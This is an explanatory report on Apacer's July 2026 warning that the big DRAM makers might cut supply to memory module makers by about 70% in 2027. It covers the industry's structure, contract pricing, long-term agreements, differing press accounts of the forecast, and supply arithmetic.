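# Apacer's July 2026 warning that DRAM supply to memory module makers could fall by 70% in 2027

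## How memory chips reach module makers such as Apacer

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the fast working memory of computers, phones and servers. A few very large companies make the chips and sell much of their output directly to the firms that build those machines. Another part goes to module makers, which buy memory chips or wafers and turn them into memory modules and storage drives. In July 2026, C.K. Chang, chief executive of the Taiwanese module maker Apacer, forecast that the big chip makers might supply module makers in 2027 with only about 30% of what they supplied in 2026.

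### The kinds of memory

DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away within a fraction of a second unless the chip keeps renewing it, so DRAM loses its data when the power goes off. NAND flash is slower and cheaper, and it keeps its data without power. Solid-state drives (SSDs), memory cards and phones use it for storage.

Most PCs and servers use a family of DRAM called DDR. DDR5, the current generation, goes into new PCs and servers. Its predecessor, DDR4, is still used in older computers and in much industrial equipment, such as factory controllers and medical devices, which manufacturers often build to the same design for many years. The two generations do not fit the same socket, so the owner of a DDR4 machine cannot switch to DDR5 when DDR4 runs short. LPDDR5X is a low-power type for phones and thin laptops. Some AI servers now use it too, so phone makers compete with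 data centres for it.

An RDIMM, or registered memory module, is the standard form of DRAM in servers. It is a circuit board of DDR4 or DDR5 chips with one extra chip, the register, which relays commands so that a processor can work with many modules at once. PC modules use broadly the same DDR5 chips, so a chip maker can shift supply from PCs to servers without building a new factory.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM dies placed beside an AI processor. It takes up more wafer area per bit than other DRAM, and chip makers sell it to the companies that design AI processors rather than to module makers. All DRAM other than HBM is called conventional DRAM. A single AI server may need HBM, either RDIMMs or LPDDR5X, and large SSDs.

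### From wafer to module

A chip maker spends several months building circuits on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. It tests the dies on the wafer, cuts them apart, packages the good ones and tests them again. It mounts some of these chips on its own modules, particularly for servers. It sells chips and modules directly to the cloud companies, server makers, PC makers and phone makers that have contracts with it, and sells other chips to module makers.

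A module maker designs the circuit board for a DRAM module, mounts the chips, programs the board's timing settings, tests the module and sells it to shops, distributors or equipment builders. For an SSD, it adds a controller and software to the flash. Some module makers buy whole wafers and arrange the cutting and packaging themselves. Some firms also buy used server chips with fresh solder contacts, known as "reball" chips, and bought more of them in 2024 because they were cheaper, according to I-Connect007's *Tight Upstream Supply and Restocking Drive 2024 DRAM Module Revenue Growth*.

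Three companies make most DRAM chips: Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Tom's Hardware's *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%* puts their combined market share at over 90%. That familiar figure is now slightly out of date by one common measure, the revenue shares published by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce. The three companies' shares add up to 91.5% for the third quarter of 2025 in TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25, Micron’s Market Share Climbs* (2025), and to 87.6% for the second quarter of 2026 in its *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*. A rival firm, Counterpoint Research, puts them at 90% in that same quarter, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*.

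Much of the lost share went to CXMT, a Chinese DRAM maker. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) lists CXMT with 9.5% of industry revenue in the second quarter, up from 7.6% in the first. Revenue share is an imperfect guide to output share, though, because a supplier that raises prices faster than its rivals gains revenue share without shipping more. Three Taiwanese makers, Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, concentrate on older types of DRAM such as DDR4 and DDR3. Nanya, the largest of the three, had second-quarter revenue of $2.6 billion, under 2% of the industry's total.

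### Apacer and its peers

Apacer was founded in April 1997 and is based in New Taipei. It makes memory modules, industrial SSDs and consumer storage, and buys from suppliers such as Samsung and SK hynix. Apacer's *Financial Statements With Independent Auditors' Report* (2026), which cover the parent company without its subsidiaries, show revenue of NT$10.24 billion in 2025, or roughly US$320 million. Memory modules accounted for NT$5.39 billion of that and flash products for NT$4.70 billion. Flash was much the larger line in 2024, but module sales grew by 89% in 2025 while flash sales grew by 14%, making DRAM the larger business.

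According to the accounts, Apacer raised NT$290 million in 2024 by selling new shares to an investment arm of Advantech, a Taiwanese maker of industrial computers. The stake was a little under 5% of the company.

Apacer's peers in Taiwan include Adata, Team Group and Transcend. Adata ranked second in the world among DRAM module makers in 2024, according to TrendForce (2025), while Team Group focused on gamers and expanded into more server memory. Transcend sells memory cards, SSDs and modules to consumers and industrial customers. All are much smaller than Kingston, an American company that took 66% of the world's module revenue in 2024, I-Connect007 reported. The next four companies together took 15%.

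A module maker buys chips, holds them for weeks or months and then sells them at the current market price, so rising prices widen its margin and falling prices can erase it. TrendForce found that Adata's strong 2024 came partly from cheap stock it had built up in 2023. Apacer's cost of goods sold was 82% of its revenue in 2025, and its inventory rose from 21% of its assets at the end of 2024 to 53% at the end of 2025.

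### Contract prices, allocation and bargaining power

Chip makers and their regular customers negotiate a contract price, usually each quarter. The spot price is what a buyer pays on the open market for chips available immediately. Spot purchases suit a firm that has misjudged its needs or has an urgent order to fill. In May 2026, for instance, DDR5 buyers were raising their bids to restock for urgent orders, while DDR4 trading was slow, according to Electronics Media's *Memory Spot Price Update*.

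In a shortage, a buyer can accept the contract price and still not get the chips, because the chip maker decides how much each customer will receive in the period (its allocation). PC makers' allocations fell short of their orders in spring 2026. Those with the largest shortfalls had to buy at higher prices from chip makers or module makers, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026). A module maker with stock can profit from selling to such customers, but chip makers were also cutting their shipments to module makers at the time.

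Large buyers protect themselves with long-term agreements (LTAs), which reserve supply, often for a year or more. Several American cloud companies have multi-year LTAs that limit how far suppliers can raise prices, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). Some of these contracts set a price band, which kept some sellers' server prices behind the market average in the last quarter of 2026, according to 蘇's *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (2026), which cites TrendForce's research. Chip makers accept a limit on price in return for committed demand, which makes it safer to pay for new capacity.

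Module makers can rarely offer anything comparable. Apacer's revenue for all of 2025 was about what Samsung earned from DRAM every day and a half in the last quarter of that year. Chip makers also profit more from server memory than from what most module makers buy, and cloud companies have been more willing to pay higher prices for it. Other buyers had to accept similar increases to keep their allocations, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026). Module makers must then recover the money from shoppers and equipment builders, some of whom will put off buying. This can in turn lower module makers' priority for supply. As retail demand for NAND flash shrank in spring 2026, chip makers gave their lowest shipping priority to the kind of wafers that module makers buy, TrendForce reported.

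Module makers have some protection within a given year. According to 蘇, during 2026 the chip makers delivered the volumes they had agreed with PC makers and module makers quarter by quarter. If that pattern holds, a deep cut is more likely to come with a new year's allocations than mid-year, which may partly explain why Chang's warning concerned 2027.

### How the shortage grew, from 2025 to mid-2026

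Memory prices were still falling at the start of 2025. In February Chang told reporters that the decline was nearly over and that prices would rise in the second quarter, according to summaries in DIGITIMES's *News tagged Apacer*. Contract prices for most products did rise that quarter, as TrendForce's *2Q25 DRAM Revenue Jumps 17.1%, SK hynix Expands Market Share* (2025) records. DDR4, which the largest chip makers were abandoning for newer types, was one of the first products to run short, and the shortages helped lift Apacer's second-quarter revenue by 44%. TrendForce reported that the chip makers had almost run out of stock by November, so they had little left to meet a further rise in demand.

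Cloud companies drove that rise. They had been buying memory mainly for the specialised servers that train AI models. As more of the work shifted to inference, or running finished models for users, they also began ordering large numbers of general-purpose servers, along with RDIMMs of many sizes. Conventional DRAM contract prices nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026. Supply could not keep up, according to TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026), because new cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, take a long time to build. For 2026, chip makers therefore had to rely mostly on moving to finer manufacturing processes that fit more bits on each wafer. The limited extra output went first to high-capacity RDIMMs for AI servers, leaving less for PCs and phones. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring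 Smartphone Production* (2026) estimates that phone makers faced second-quarter price increases of at least 70–75% even for LPDDR4X, an older low-power type.

| Quarter | Conventional DRAM contract price, change from previous quarter | DRAM industry revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | Up for most products | $31.6 billion | TrendForce |
| Q3 2025 | Up significantly | $41.4 billion | TrendForce |
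| Q4 2025 | Up 45–50% | $53.6 billion | TrendForce |
| Q1 2026 | Up 93–98% | $97 billion | TrendForce |
| Q2 2026 | Up 58–63% (forecast) | $154.7 billion | TrendForce for the price, TrendForce for revenue |

In October, Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) reported a higher figure for the second quarter of 2026, a price rise of about 80%. TrendForce had relayed this figure from other reports, and it is well above the firm's own forecast. The two numbers may cover different mixes of products. Industry revenue grew by 59.5% that quarter while the volume shipped grew only modestly, which seems to fit the lower range better. The comparison is rough, however, because revenue includes HBM, whose contract prices fell in 2026 and would have pulled the average down. Conventional contract prices in the second quarter of 2026 were between 4.4 and 4.8 times their level of three quarters earlier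 if TrendForce's forecast is used, or more than five times if the 80% figure is used.

Price increases on this scale were very profitable for a company holding stock. Apacer's group revenue reached NT$7.04 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and nearly half of it was gross profit, according to Han's *Memory module maker Apacer beats full-year 2025 profit in first quarter*. Net profit in the second quarter was NT$2.7 billion, about three times the company's profit for all of 2025. By early July, price increases were expected to slow. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast a third-quarter rise of 13–18%, with PC and phone makers close to the limit of what they could afford.

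## What Apacer's CEO said in July 2026

Chang forecast that the major DRAM makers might supply module makers with about 70% less DRAM in 2027 than in 2026. Chang spoke at Apacer's investor conference on 24 July 2026 and gave media interviews afterwards. Tom's Hardware published the fullest account on 29 July. It does not separate the conference remarks from the interview remarks, and it paraphrases the forecast, so Chang's exact words are uncertain.

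### From the conference to the headlines

Apacer was very profitable when it held the conference. Its second-quarter profit was a record, up 45.7% from the first quarter, and its first-half profit was almost 20 times that of a year earlier (Han, *Apacer 2Q26 profit tops full-year record on memory shortage*, 2026).

Taiwan's Central News Agency published a report, *宇瞻：AI驅動記憶體進入超級週期 缺貨至2027年中* (2026), that same afternoon. In Chang's view, building AI infrastructure had pushed the memory industry into a "supercycle", an upswing longer and larger than its usual booms, and prices had further to rise. Chang expected severe shortages of both DRAM and NAND flash in the second half of 2026, and continued scarcity until mid-2027. Neither the headline nor the summary of the report includes the 30% figure.

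Three days later, *AI挤占DRAM颗粒供应 又一模组厂预警“无货可卖”风险* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet STAR Market Daily republished by 东方财富网, reported that Apacer expected the DRAM available to module makers to keep shrinking. This was closer to the forecast, but the company gave no percentage. It expected the imbalance to last at least through the first half of 2027, and said that what followed would depend on chip makers' expansion and AI demand.

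*Memory module maker Apacer warns 2027 DRAM supply could fall 70%* (Han, 2026), in print by the morning of 28 July, gave the percentage and also reported that Chang expected smaller price increases but a severe DRAM shortage in the second half of 2026. This order of events suggests that Chang gave the number in an interview and not at the conference, but the evidence is weak because a reporter covering a results conference may well lead with the general outlook and leave a striking number for later.

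### How the forecast changed in print

Published reports differ slightly on the size of the cut. Tom's Hardware has "more than 70%" in its headline but "just 30%" of the 2026 amount in its text, a cut of exactly 70%. Niederste-Berg's German article, *DRAM-Versorgung soll 2027 einbrechen*, puts the loss at about 70%. *知名内存大厂警告：2027年DRAM恐面临严重短缺！* (2026), from the Chinese gaming site 3DM, has chip makers supplying less than 30% of the 2026 level. But 3DM took its story from another site, Playground, and got Chang's given name wrong, so it is poor evidence for a deeper cut. "About 30%" of the 2026 level is the safest wording, and Chang was giving a round number anyway.

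The outlets differ much more on what would shrink. Han's headline identifies Apacer as a module maker but refers only to "2027 DRAM supply", without specifying supply to module makers. TweakTown's headline, *Memory supply could plummet 70% as AI's endless hunger devours global production*, is broader still, and according to its summary, manufacturers would release only about 30% of their 2026 capacity. The headline from the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe (财联社), *又一家大厂警告！宇瞻科技CEO称明年全球DRAM供应量将下降70%* (2026), warns that global DRAM supply will fall by 70% next year. The article's text narrows this to "traditional" DRAM worldwide.

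Two other outlets used categories in between. Digital Citizen's *Commodity DRAM Supply Could Fall Sharply in 2027 as HBM Demand Expands* applies the 30% to commodity DRAM, meaning standard chips that many customers can use. It adds that the outlook is uncertain because it rests on executives' comments. Outlook Respawn's *AI Memory Demand Could Cut Consumer Supply by 70% in 2027* (2026) applies the cut to consumer supply.

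The evidence clearly favours the narrow reading. According to Tom's Hardware, Chang was referring to what the major chip makers may allocate to companies such as Apacer, not to a 70% fall in world production. In the STAR Market Daily article, written before the 70% headlines, Apacer also talks about supply to module makers.

Chang's figures make it very hard to believe that the 70% drop refers to world DRAM output. Chang estimated that servers already take about 60% of DRAM capacity. If world output fell to 30% of its 2026 level, server buyers would lose about half of their supply even if they took every remaining chip. Yet Chang attributed the shortage to chip makers giving more capacity to servers.

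The version limited to conventional DRAM has a similar problem. Conventional DRAM includes the DDR5 in server modules and the LPDDR5X in some AI servers, and Apacer said chip makers were directing new capacity to both. 财联社 also cites a forecast that contradicts its own headline. The forecast is for memory supply to grow by 20% a year in 2027 and 2028, and for non-HBM supply to grow by 15%. Demand for non-HBM memory grows faster, at 22%, so a shortage can worsen while output rises.

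Outlook Respawn's version is closer to what Chang meant, because shoppers buy many of the modules these companies make. But module makers also sell to factories and telecoms firms, and most consumers get their memory inside a PC or phone whose manufacturer buys directly from the chip makers. A 70% cut in supply to module makers would therefore not cut consumers' total supply by the same proportion.

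### Servers, prices and the risk of running out

The 60% estimate also changed as it spread. Tom's Hardware reported that Chang was referring to all server-related uses, while Outlook Respawn assigned the same share to AI data centres alone. The difference matters because cloud companies were also buying large numbers of general-purpose servers. The estimate is a share of capacity, and HBM uses more wafer area per bit than other DRAM, so servers would probably account for less than 60% of output measured in bits.

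Chang expected DRAM contract prices to rise by about 30% in the third quarter of 2026 and NAND prices by more than 20%, with slower growth in the fourth quarter. A 30% rise would be about half the increase TrendForce had forecast for conventional DRAM in the second quarter. Tom's Hardware linked the slowdown to consumers deciding that memory was too expensive. Slower price growth would therefore not mean that module makers were getting more chips.

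Other forecasts for the third quarter varied widely:

| Forecaster | DRAM contract prices | NAND contract prices |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, 3 July | Up 13–18% (conventional DRAM) | Up 10–15% |
| Adata, by 8 July | Up 20–30% | Up 35–40% |
| Chang, late July | Up about 30% | Up more than 20% |

The Adata figures came from its chairman, Simon Chen, who was describing price increases that memory makers had announced to customers. TrendForce's *Memory Rally Extends as ADATA Reportedly Sees Q3 DRAM Prices Up 20-30%* (2026) calls them broadly in line with the firm's own forecast, though the bottom of Adata's DRAM range is above the top of TrendForce's. The two module makers may have been facing larger increases than the average customer. TrendForce's figure covers the whole market, including cloud companies whose long-term agreements limit price rises.

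Chang saw the strongest pricing in DDR5 RDIMMs, whose prices had already risen among the most steeply and had the most room to rise further. Demand from AI servers, business storage and industrial computers was strong, while PC and phone buyers were more sensitive to price. Apacer also expected DDR4 demand to recover somewhat, because DDR5's high price was leading some manufacturers to reconsider the older type, according to 东方财富网. Limited supply would keep DDR4 prices from falling far.

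Chang thought failing to get chips was a greater danger for Apacer than overpaying for them. A module maker that overpays loses money if prices fall before it sells, but one without chips has nothing to sell, and its industrial customers may have to redesign a product or find another supplier. Apacer was therefore building up its inventory and arranging a loan to buy more. It saw no evidence that prices were about to collapse, and Chang did not expect Chinese producers to ease the shortage quickly.

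Apacer had an interest in warning of a shortage, and Chang had little reason to understate it. The company held a large stock of memory, so it would benefit if customers expected scarcity and ordered early. The forecast also helped justify that stock to shareholders. But it was not simply a sales pitch, because a 70% cut in supply would hurt Apacer once the stock ran out. High prices could make up for some of the lost volume, but probably not for a loss of that size year after year.

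### What Chang had said in June

Chang had already given much of the July message in early June. He described the big three's transfer of capacity as an irreversible trend, according to DIGITIMES's *DDR4缺口難解 宇瞻擬建多元供應、看好記憶體晴空萬里到2027* (2026). He said that DRAM and flash would stay in short supply, and that the memory industry would enjoy "clear skies" until at least the first half of 2027. The English version, Han's *Apacer targets industrial memory demand as DDR4 shortages drive profits through 2027* (2026), translates the transfer of capacity as "foundry shifts". This could mislead readers, because a foundry normally means a factory that makes chips designed by other companies. Chang was talking about which products the memory makers choose to produce in their own factories.

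In June, Chang spoke mainly about DDR4. The big three had stopped expanding its production, leaving a severe shortage for makers of telecoms equipment, cars and drones. Chang estimated that 70–80% of the world's networking applications still relied heavily on DDR4. Some newer designs had begun to use DDR5, but it was expensive and in short supply too, so Chang did not expect these customers' shortages to ease before mid-2027.

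Apacer's own supply situation sounded fairly comfortable at the time. It had stable long-term supply relationships with Samsung and Nanya, had just secured another batch of DDR4, and was testing Nanya's DDR5. It was also considering buying DDR4 from Winbond.

By late July, Chang's minimum estimate of how long the shortage would last had not changed, nor had Chang's explanation for it. Chang had added the 30% figure and a stronger warning about getting no supply. Chang may have learned something about 2027 allocations in the weeks between, or may only have put a number on an existing view.

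Calling the shift "irreversible" is also a stronger claim than the July forecast requires, since chip makers need only keep favouring servers through 2027 for it to come true. They can move some production back to PC memory if it becomes more profitable, as Chang's own emphasis on price and margin suggests.

### What the 30% figure leaves open

The baseline for the 70% cut is unclear. Tom's Hardware compares 2027 supply with the amount supplied in 2026, while 财联社 puts it at 30% of 2026 "target capacity", which could be a different quantity. If chip makers planned to send module makers 100 units in 2026 but delivered only 80, supplying 30 in 2027 would be a 70% cut from the plan but a 62.5% cut from deliveries. The 2026 total was still an estimate in July. It is also unclear whether Chang was counting bits, chips or wafers.

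If the 30% covers all of 2027, module makers would face a shortage well beyond the middle of the year. Even if they received nothing in the first half, they would get only 60% of the 2026 rate in the second. Apacer had been noncommittal about the second half of 2027, which is hard to reconcile with such a low figure for the full year. Chang may have meant the rate of supply early in 2027, or may not have calculated the figure for each half separately.

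It is also unclear which suppliers the forecast covers. It probably leaves out smaller ones such as Nanya, because Apacer's explanation concerned the big three and Tom's Hardware refers to "major" manufacturers. If so, a module maker's total supply could fall by less than 70%. For example, a company that bought 80% of its DRAM from the big three and 20% elsewhere would still have 44% of its 2026 supply if the big three cut deliveries by 70% and the others held theirs steady. Apacer's relationship with Nanya could partly protect it in this way, mainly in DDR4.

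Which buyers Chang meant matters just as much. Kingston took about two-thirds of the world's module revenue in 2024. If revenue is a fair guide to volume, a 70% fall in supply to module makers as a group would require Kingston to lose more than half of its supply, even if every other module maker received nothing. Chang may have meant that, but a cut this large is more plausible for Apacer and other small buyers than for Kingston, and Chang would have known much more about the small buyers' position.

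The hardest question to settle is whether the figure came from the chip makers or from Chang's own judgement. Some evidence suggests that suppliers had provided information. 东方财富网 reported that Apacer based its prediction of shrinking supply on the chip makers' supply plans. Apacer could also have had an indication of its own allocation when Chang spoke, because industry sources quoted on 4 August in DIGITIMES's *2027全年記憶體產能提前售罄 買家「祕而不宣」只怕買不夠* (2026) said that talks on 2027 allocations had recently finished.

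Even so, Chang could not have known from an indication to Apacer what every other module maker would receive. Tom's Hardware presents the 30% as Chang's projection and does not attribute it to a notice from any chip maker. Most likely, suppliers had signalled a large reduction and Chang estimated its size for module makers in general. *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) reports that Gerry Chen, general manager of Team Group, spoke of what appear to have been supply notices that module makers had recently received, but he did so in mid-September, more than seven weeks after the investor conference.

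## The case that AI buyers will take most of the module makers' supply

Chang's forecast could come true even if global DRAM output grows in 2027. If chip makers serve their direct customers first, module makers get only what remains, and a small remainder can shrink quickly when direct customers' purchases grow faster than output. For supply to fall by 70%, AI buyers would have to take most of the growth in output, and chip makers would have to let module makers bear most of the shortfall.

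### Why HBM takes so many wafers

Manish Bhatia, who runs Micron's global operations, said at an investor conference in May 2026 that HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM, according to Otto's *Micron* (2026). Five months earlier, Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) had put the ratio between HBM and DDR5 at three to one. Micron expects the ratio to rise with each new generation of HBM.

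Part of the reason is that an HBM die is larger than an ordinary memory die that holds the same amount of data. It needs room for the many vertical connections that carry signals through the stack, and for circuits that move far more data at once. Fewer dies therefore fit on a wafer. Stacking then wastes some of them, because one bad die or connection can ruin a whole stack. If each layer of a 12-layer stack had a 99% chance of surviving assembly, for example, about 11% of stacks would fail, and the chip maker would lose the good dies in them too.

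Other estimates are similar to Micron's. TrendForce (2025) reported that a gigabyte of HBM takes four times as much production capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that HBM will take 22% of the big three's wafers by the end of 2026 but provide 9% of DRAM bits, which implies a ratio of about 2.9. That ratio should be a little lower than Micron's because Micron compares HBM with DDR5, while TrendForce's shares compare it with all other DRAM, including older types that fit fewer bits on a wafer.

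At a three-to-one ratio, a chip maker gives up 30 gigabytes of DDR5 for every 10 gigabytes of HBM. TrendForce expects HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by 50–60% in 2027 and still fall short of demand. It also expects HBM's share of the big three's wafers to reach 30% by the end of that year. If total wafer input grows by 12%, the rate in a forecast that 财联社 reported in July, conventional DRAM will get almost no extra wafers, with 78.4 in 2027 for every 78 in 2026. Nearly all the growth in conventional DRAM output would then have to come from more bits per wafer. This estimate is rough because it combines two forecasts.

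### Server buyers and the remaining chips

Servers also take much of the conventional DRAM. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) forecasts that server shipments will grow faster in 2027 than the 17% rate of 2026 and that each server will contain more memory, while phone and notebook shipments will fall again.

Cloud companies can outbid most other buyers. According to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), their capital spending will rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and memory's share of it will rise from 47% to 68%. These figures imply that cloud companies will spend more than twice as much on memory in 2027 as in 2026, but the volume they buy will grow by far less because higher prices account for much of the increase.

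Chip makers have had good reason to favour server modules. TrendForce found that in the first quarter of 2026, a wafer used for 64-gigabyte DDR5 RDIMMs began to earn more revenue than one used for HBM. Suppliers set HBM prices only once a year, so those prices had not caught up. TrendForce expects them to rise steeply in 2027, which could draw wafers back to HBM, but makers of PC modules would not benefit from either use.

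Server memory may no longer earn more than PC memory. The table compares Micron's operating margins in its fiscal fourth quarter, which ends around the start of September, using figures from Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*.

| Micron business unit | Operating margin, 2025 | Operating margin, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Memory | 48% | 76% |
| Core Data Center | 25% | 85% |
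| Mobile and Client (phones and PCs) | 29% | 88% |
| Automotive and Embedded | 20% | 79% |

Micron's phone and PC unit had the highest margin in 2026, yet it was the only one to ship less memory that quarter. Weak demand may explain some of the fall. Micron may also have put customers with firm contracts ahead of more profitable sales. If so, contracts matter more to Chang's case than profit does. The margins also weaken the case somewhat, because a chip maker that has met its commitments has little financial reason to hold back PC memory.

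### How long-term agreements rank customers

Long-term agreements (LTAs) shift shortfalls onto customers without them. Suppose a chip maker plans to produce 100 units and has promised 75 of them under binding contracts. If it produces only 95, it has 20 units left for everyone else instead of 25, so a 5% drop in production cuts supply to customers without contracts by 20%.

Micron (2026) said on its June earnings call that it had signed 16 supply agreements, covering about 20% of its DRAM volume. Four were with very large customers, three with medium-sized ones and nine with smaller companies in the car industry. The agreements typically run for five years, or three for customers in the car industry. They are "take-or-pay" contracts, meaning that the customer must pay for the agreed volume even if it no longer wants it.

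Customers backed these agreements with $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, according to *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That averages almost $1.4 billion per agreement, more than four times Apacer's 2025 revenue. The car suppliers presumably put up far less than the average, so being small does not rule a company out. But the largest contracts set a minimum price, so a module maker that agreed to one could lose heavily if the price of finished modules collapsed.

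By the end of September, Micron had 26 multi-year agreements backed by $32 billion, and customers had committed to buy more than 75% of its 2027 output, according to *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%* (鲍, 2026). Most of its negotiations had moved on to 2028. The 75% probably includes shorter commitments, since Micron expected the multi-year agreements to provide only 35% to 50% of its revenue up to 2030.

The other two large chip makers were moving in the same direction. Chen (2026) reported in *Samsung* that the company was putting 60–70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements. SK hynix was considering a new form of long-term contract in April, according to Digital Today (2026). In July, its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said that buyers were locking in long-term supply (Quartz, 2026). A blog post, Borecraft's *Adata says DRAM and NAND are up 40% in Q2* (2026), relays reports that SK hynix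 was close to a multi-year DDR5 agreement with Microsoft and was discussing a five-year deal with Google. Deals like these would reserve DDR5 chips that could otherwise go into PC modules.

PC makers, phone makers and cloud companies that want more than their contracts provide can all compete with module makers for uncontracted output. However, chip makers may prefer to leave some output uncontracted. Micron's largest agreements cap the price of existing products at about the market level of the second quarter of 2026, so if market prices rise above that, a buyer without a contract pays more than a cloud company with one.

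### How the remainder can collapse while supply grows

财联社 reports a forecast that non-HBM supply will grow 15% a year and demand 22%, but attributes it only to "a report". Digital Citizen credits the same numbers to unnamed industry projections, so it is hard to judge how the forecaster reached them. The numbers are at least consistent with one another. About half of the new wafers would go to HBM. If HBM starts with 22% of all wafers, conventional DRAM would get about 8% more wafers, and a 7% gain in bits per wafer would bring its supply growth to 15%.

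These growth rates are enough to cut module makers' supply deeply. Suppose the supply of conventional DRAM in 2026 is 100 units, with 10 going to module makers and 90 to direct customers. In 2027 the supply rises to 115 units. If direct customers take 22% more, they get 109.8, which leaves module makers with 5.2, a fall of 48%. To produce Chang's 70% cut, direct customers would have to take about 24% more.

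The general formula is short. If *m* is the module makers' share of supply in 2026, *s* is the growth in total supply and *g* is the growth in what direct customers take, the change in module makers' supply is:

[(1 + *s*) − (1 − *m*)(1 + *g*)] / *m* − 1

Because the formula divides by *m*, any gap between the two growth rates has a larger effect on module makers when their share is small. If they start with 20 units instead of 10, the same 22% growth in what direct customers take cuts module makers' supply by only 13%, and a 70% cut would require direct customers to take 36% more.

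The 10% and 20% shares are assumptions. Tom's Hardware's account of Chang's reasoning gives no figure for module makers' share, but Chang's estimate that servers take about 60% of DRAM capacity allows a rough check. If HBM accounts for 22 points of that 60%, servers use 38 of the 78 wafers left for conventional DRAM, or just under half. Module makers would have to get most of their chips from the other half, which they share with phone makers, PC makers, car makers and other buyers. A 20% share of all conventional DRAM would be about two-fifths of that half, which seems high.

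The result also depends heavily on how fast supply grows. TrendForce's *AI Wave & DRAM Deficits* (2026) forecasts that total DRAM bit output will grow by 24% in 2027, compared with 20% in the forecast 财联社 reported. Non-HBM supply would then grow by about 18% if HBM's share of bits rises from 9% to 13%, as TrendForce estimated in June, or by nearer 21% if HBM shipments grow by 50–60%, as it estimated in August. The table shows how module makers' supply would change in 2027 if direct customers took 22% more in every case.

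| Module makers' share of 2026 supply (assumed) | Total supply up 15% | Total supply up 18% | Total supply up 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Nothing left | Down 58% | Up 2% |
| 10% | Down 48% | Down 18% | Up 12% |
| 20% | Down 13% | Up 2% | Up 17% |

A change of a few percentage points in supply or demand can therefore determine whether module makers face a severe cut, a mild one, or growth. The investment bank UBS expects memory demand to outpace supply by 17 percentage points through 2027, according to Zafar's *UBS doubles its DRAM price forecast as memory demand outpaces supply* (2026). This gap may cover more than one year. If it applied to 2027 alone, and supply grew by 15%, direct customers would want more than the entire supply and module makers might get nothing.

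Unmet demand from 2026 could also deepen the cut. TrendForce estimates that DRAM supply that year is 1–2% below demand. If all of the shortfall fell on direct customers, they wanted 91 or 92 units in 2026, not 90. Growth of 22% from that level would leave module makers with 2.8 to 4 units in 2027, a cut of 60–72%. The growth rates 财联社 reported could therefore produce Chang's figure if module makers start with about 10% of supply and direct customers get everything they want. The match is only approximate because TrendForce's estimate covers all DRAM, including HBM.

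For direct customers' demand to grow by 22% while phone and notebook shipments fall, server buyers would have to provide nearly all of the growth. Suppose servers take 49 of the 100 units in 2026, and other direct customers take 41 in both 2026 and 2027. Server purchases would then have to grow by about 40%, which would happen if server shipments rose by 20% and each server used 17% more conventional DRAM. That is demanding but believable. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK hynix's parent group, said customers had asked the company for 60–100% more AI memory in 2027 than in 2026 (The Korea Herald, *Chey Tae-won expects memory demand to far exceed supply through 2027*, 2026). However, buyers often ask for more than they need in a shortage, and "AI memory" may mean mostly HBM.

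The most questionable assumption is that direct customers get everything they want before module makers get anything. If every buyer's demand grew by 22% and buyers shared the shortfall in proportion to demand, module makers would receive 15% more, like everyone else. If direct customers got 20% more instead of 22%, module makers would lose 30%. In practice, direct customers do get less than they want, as PC makers did in spring 2026. Micron's customers were receiving only about half of the DRAM they asked for in November, according to Kota Nosaka, president of its Japanese subsidiary, in EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026).

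Nosaka's figure is far larger than TrendForce's 1–2% shortfall. Part of the difference may come from buyers asking several chip makers for the same memory. Even so, direct customers with unfilled orders could take a lot of extra output before any of it reached module makers.

### Who agrees with Chang

Kwak gave a similar warning two weeks before Apacer's investor conference. In a Reuters interview on 10 July (Yang and Li, 2026, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027*), Kwak called 2027 the worst year for supply in the industry's history, because customers kept asking for more while SK hynix's capacity was limited. Kwak expected demand to exceed that capacity even beyond 2030. Chen reported that Samsung also expected the shortage to be more severe in 2027 than in 2026, and to last through 2028.

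Two other Taiwanese module makers gave similar warnings in early August. Transcend's suppliers had warned that supply in 2027 could be even tighter than in 2026 (Han, 2026, *Transcend warns memory shortage could extend through 2027*). Adata expected the same for DRAM, with prices rising through the first half of 2027 (Han, 2026, *Adata sees memory uptrend extend into 1H27*). These statements support Chang on the direction of supply but not on the size of the cut, since "tighter" could mean a cut of 10% or 70%.

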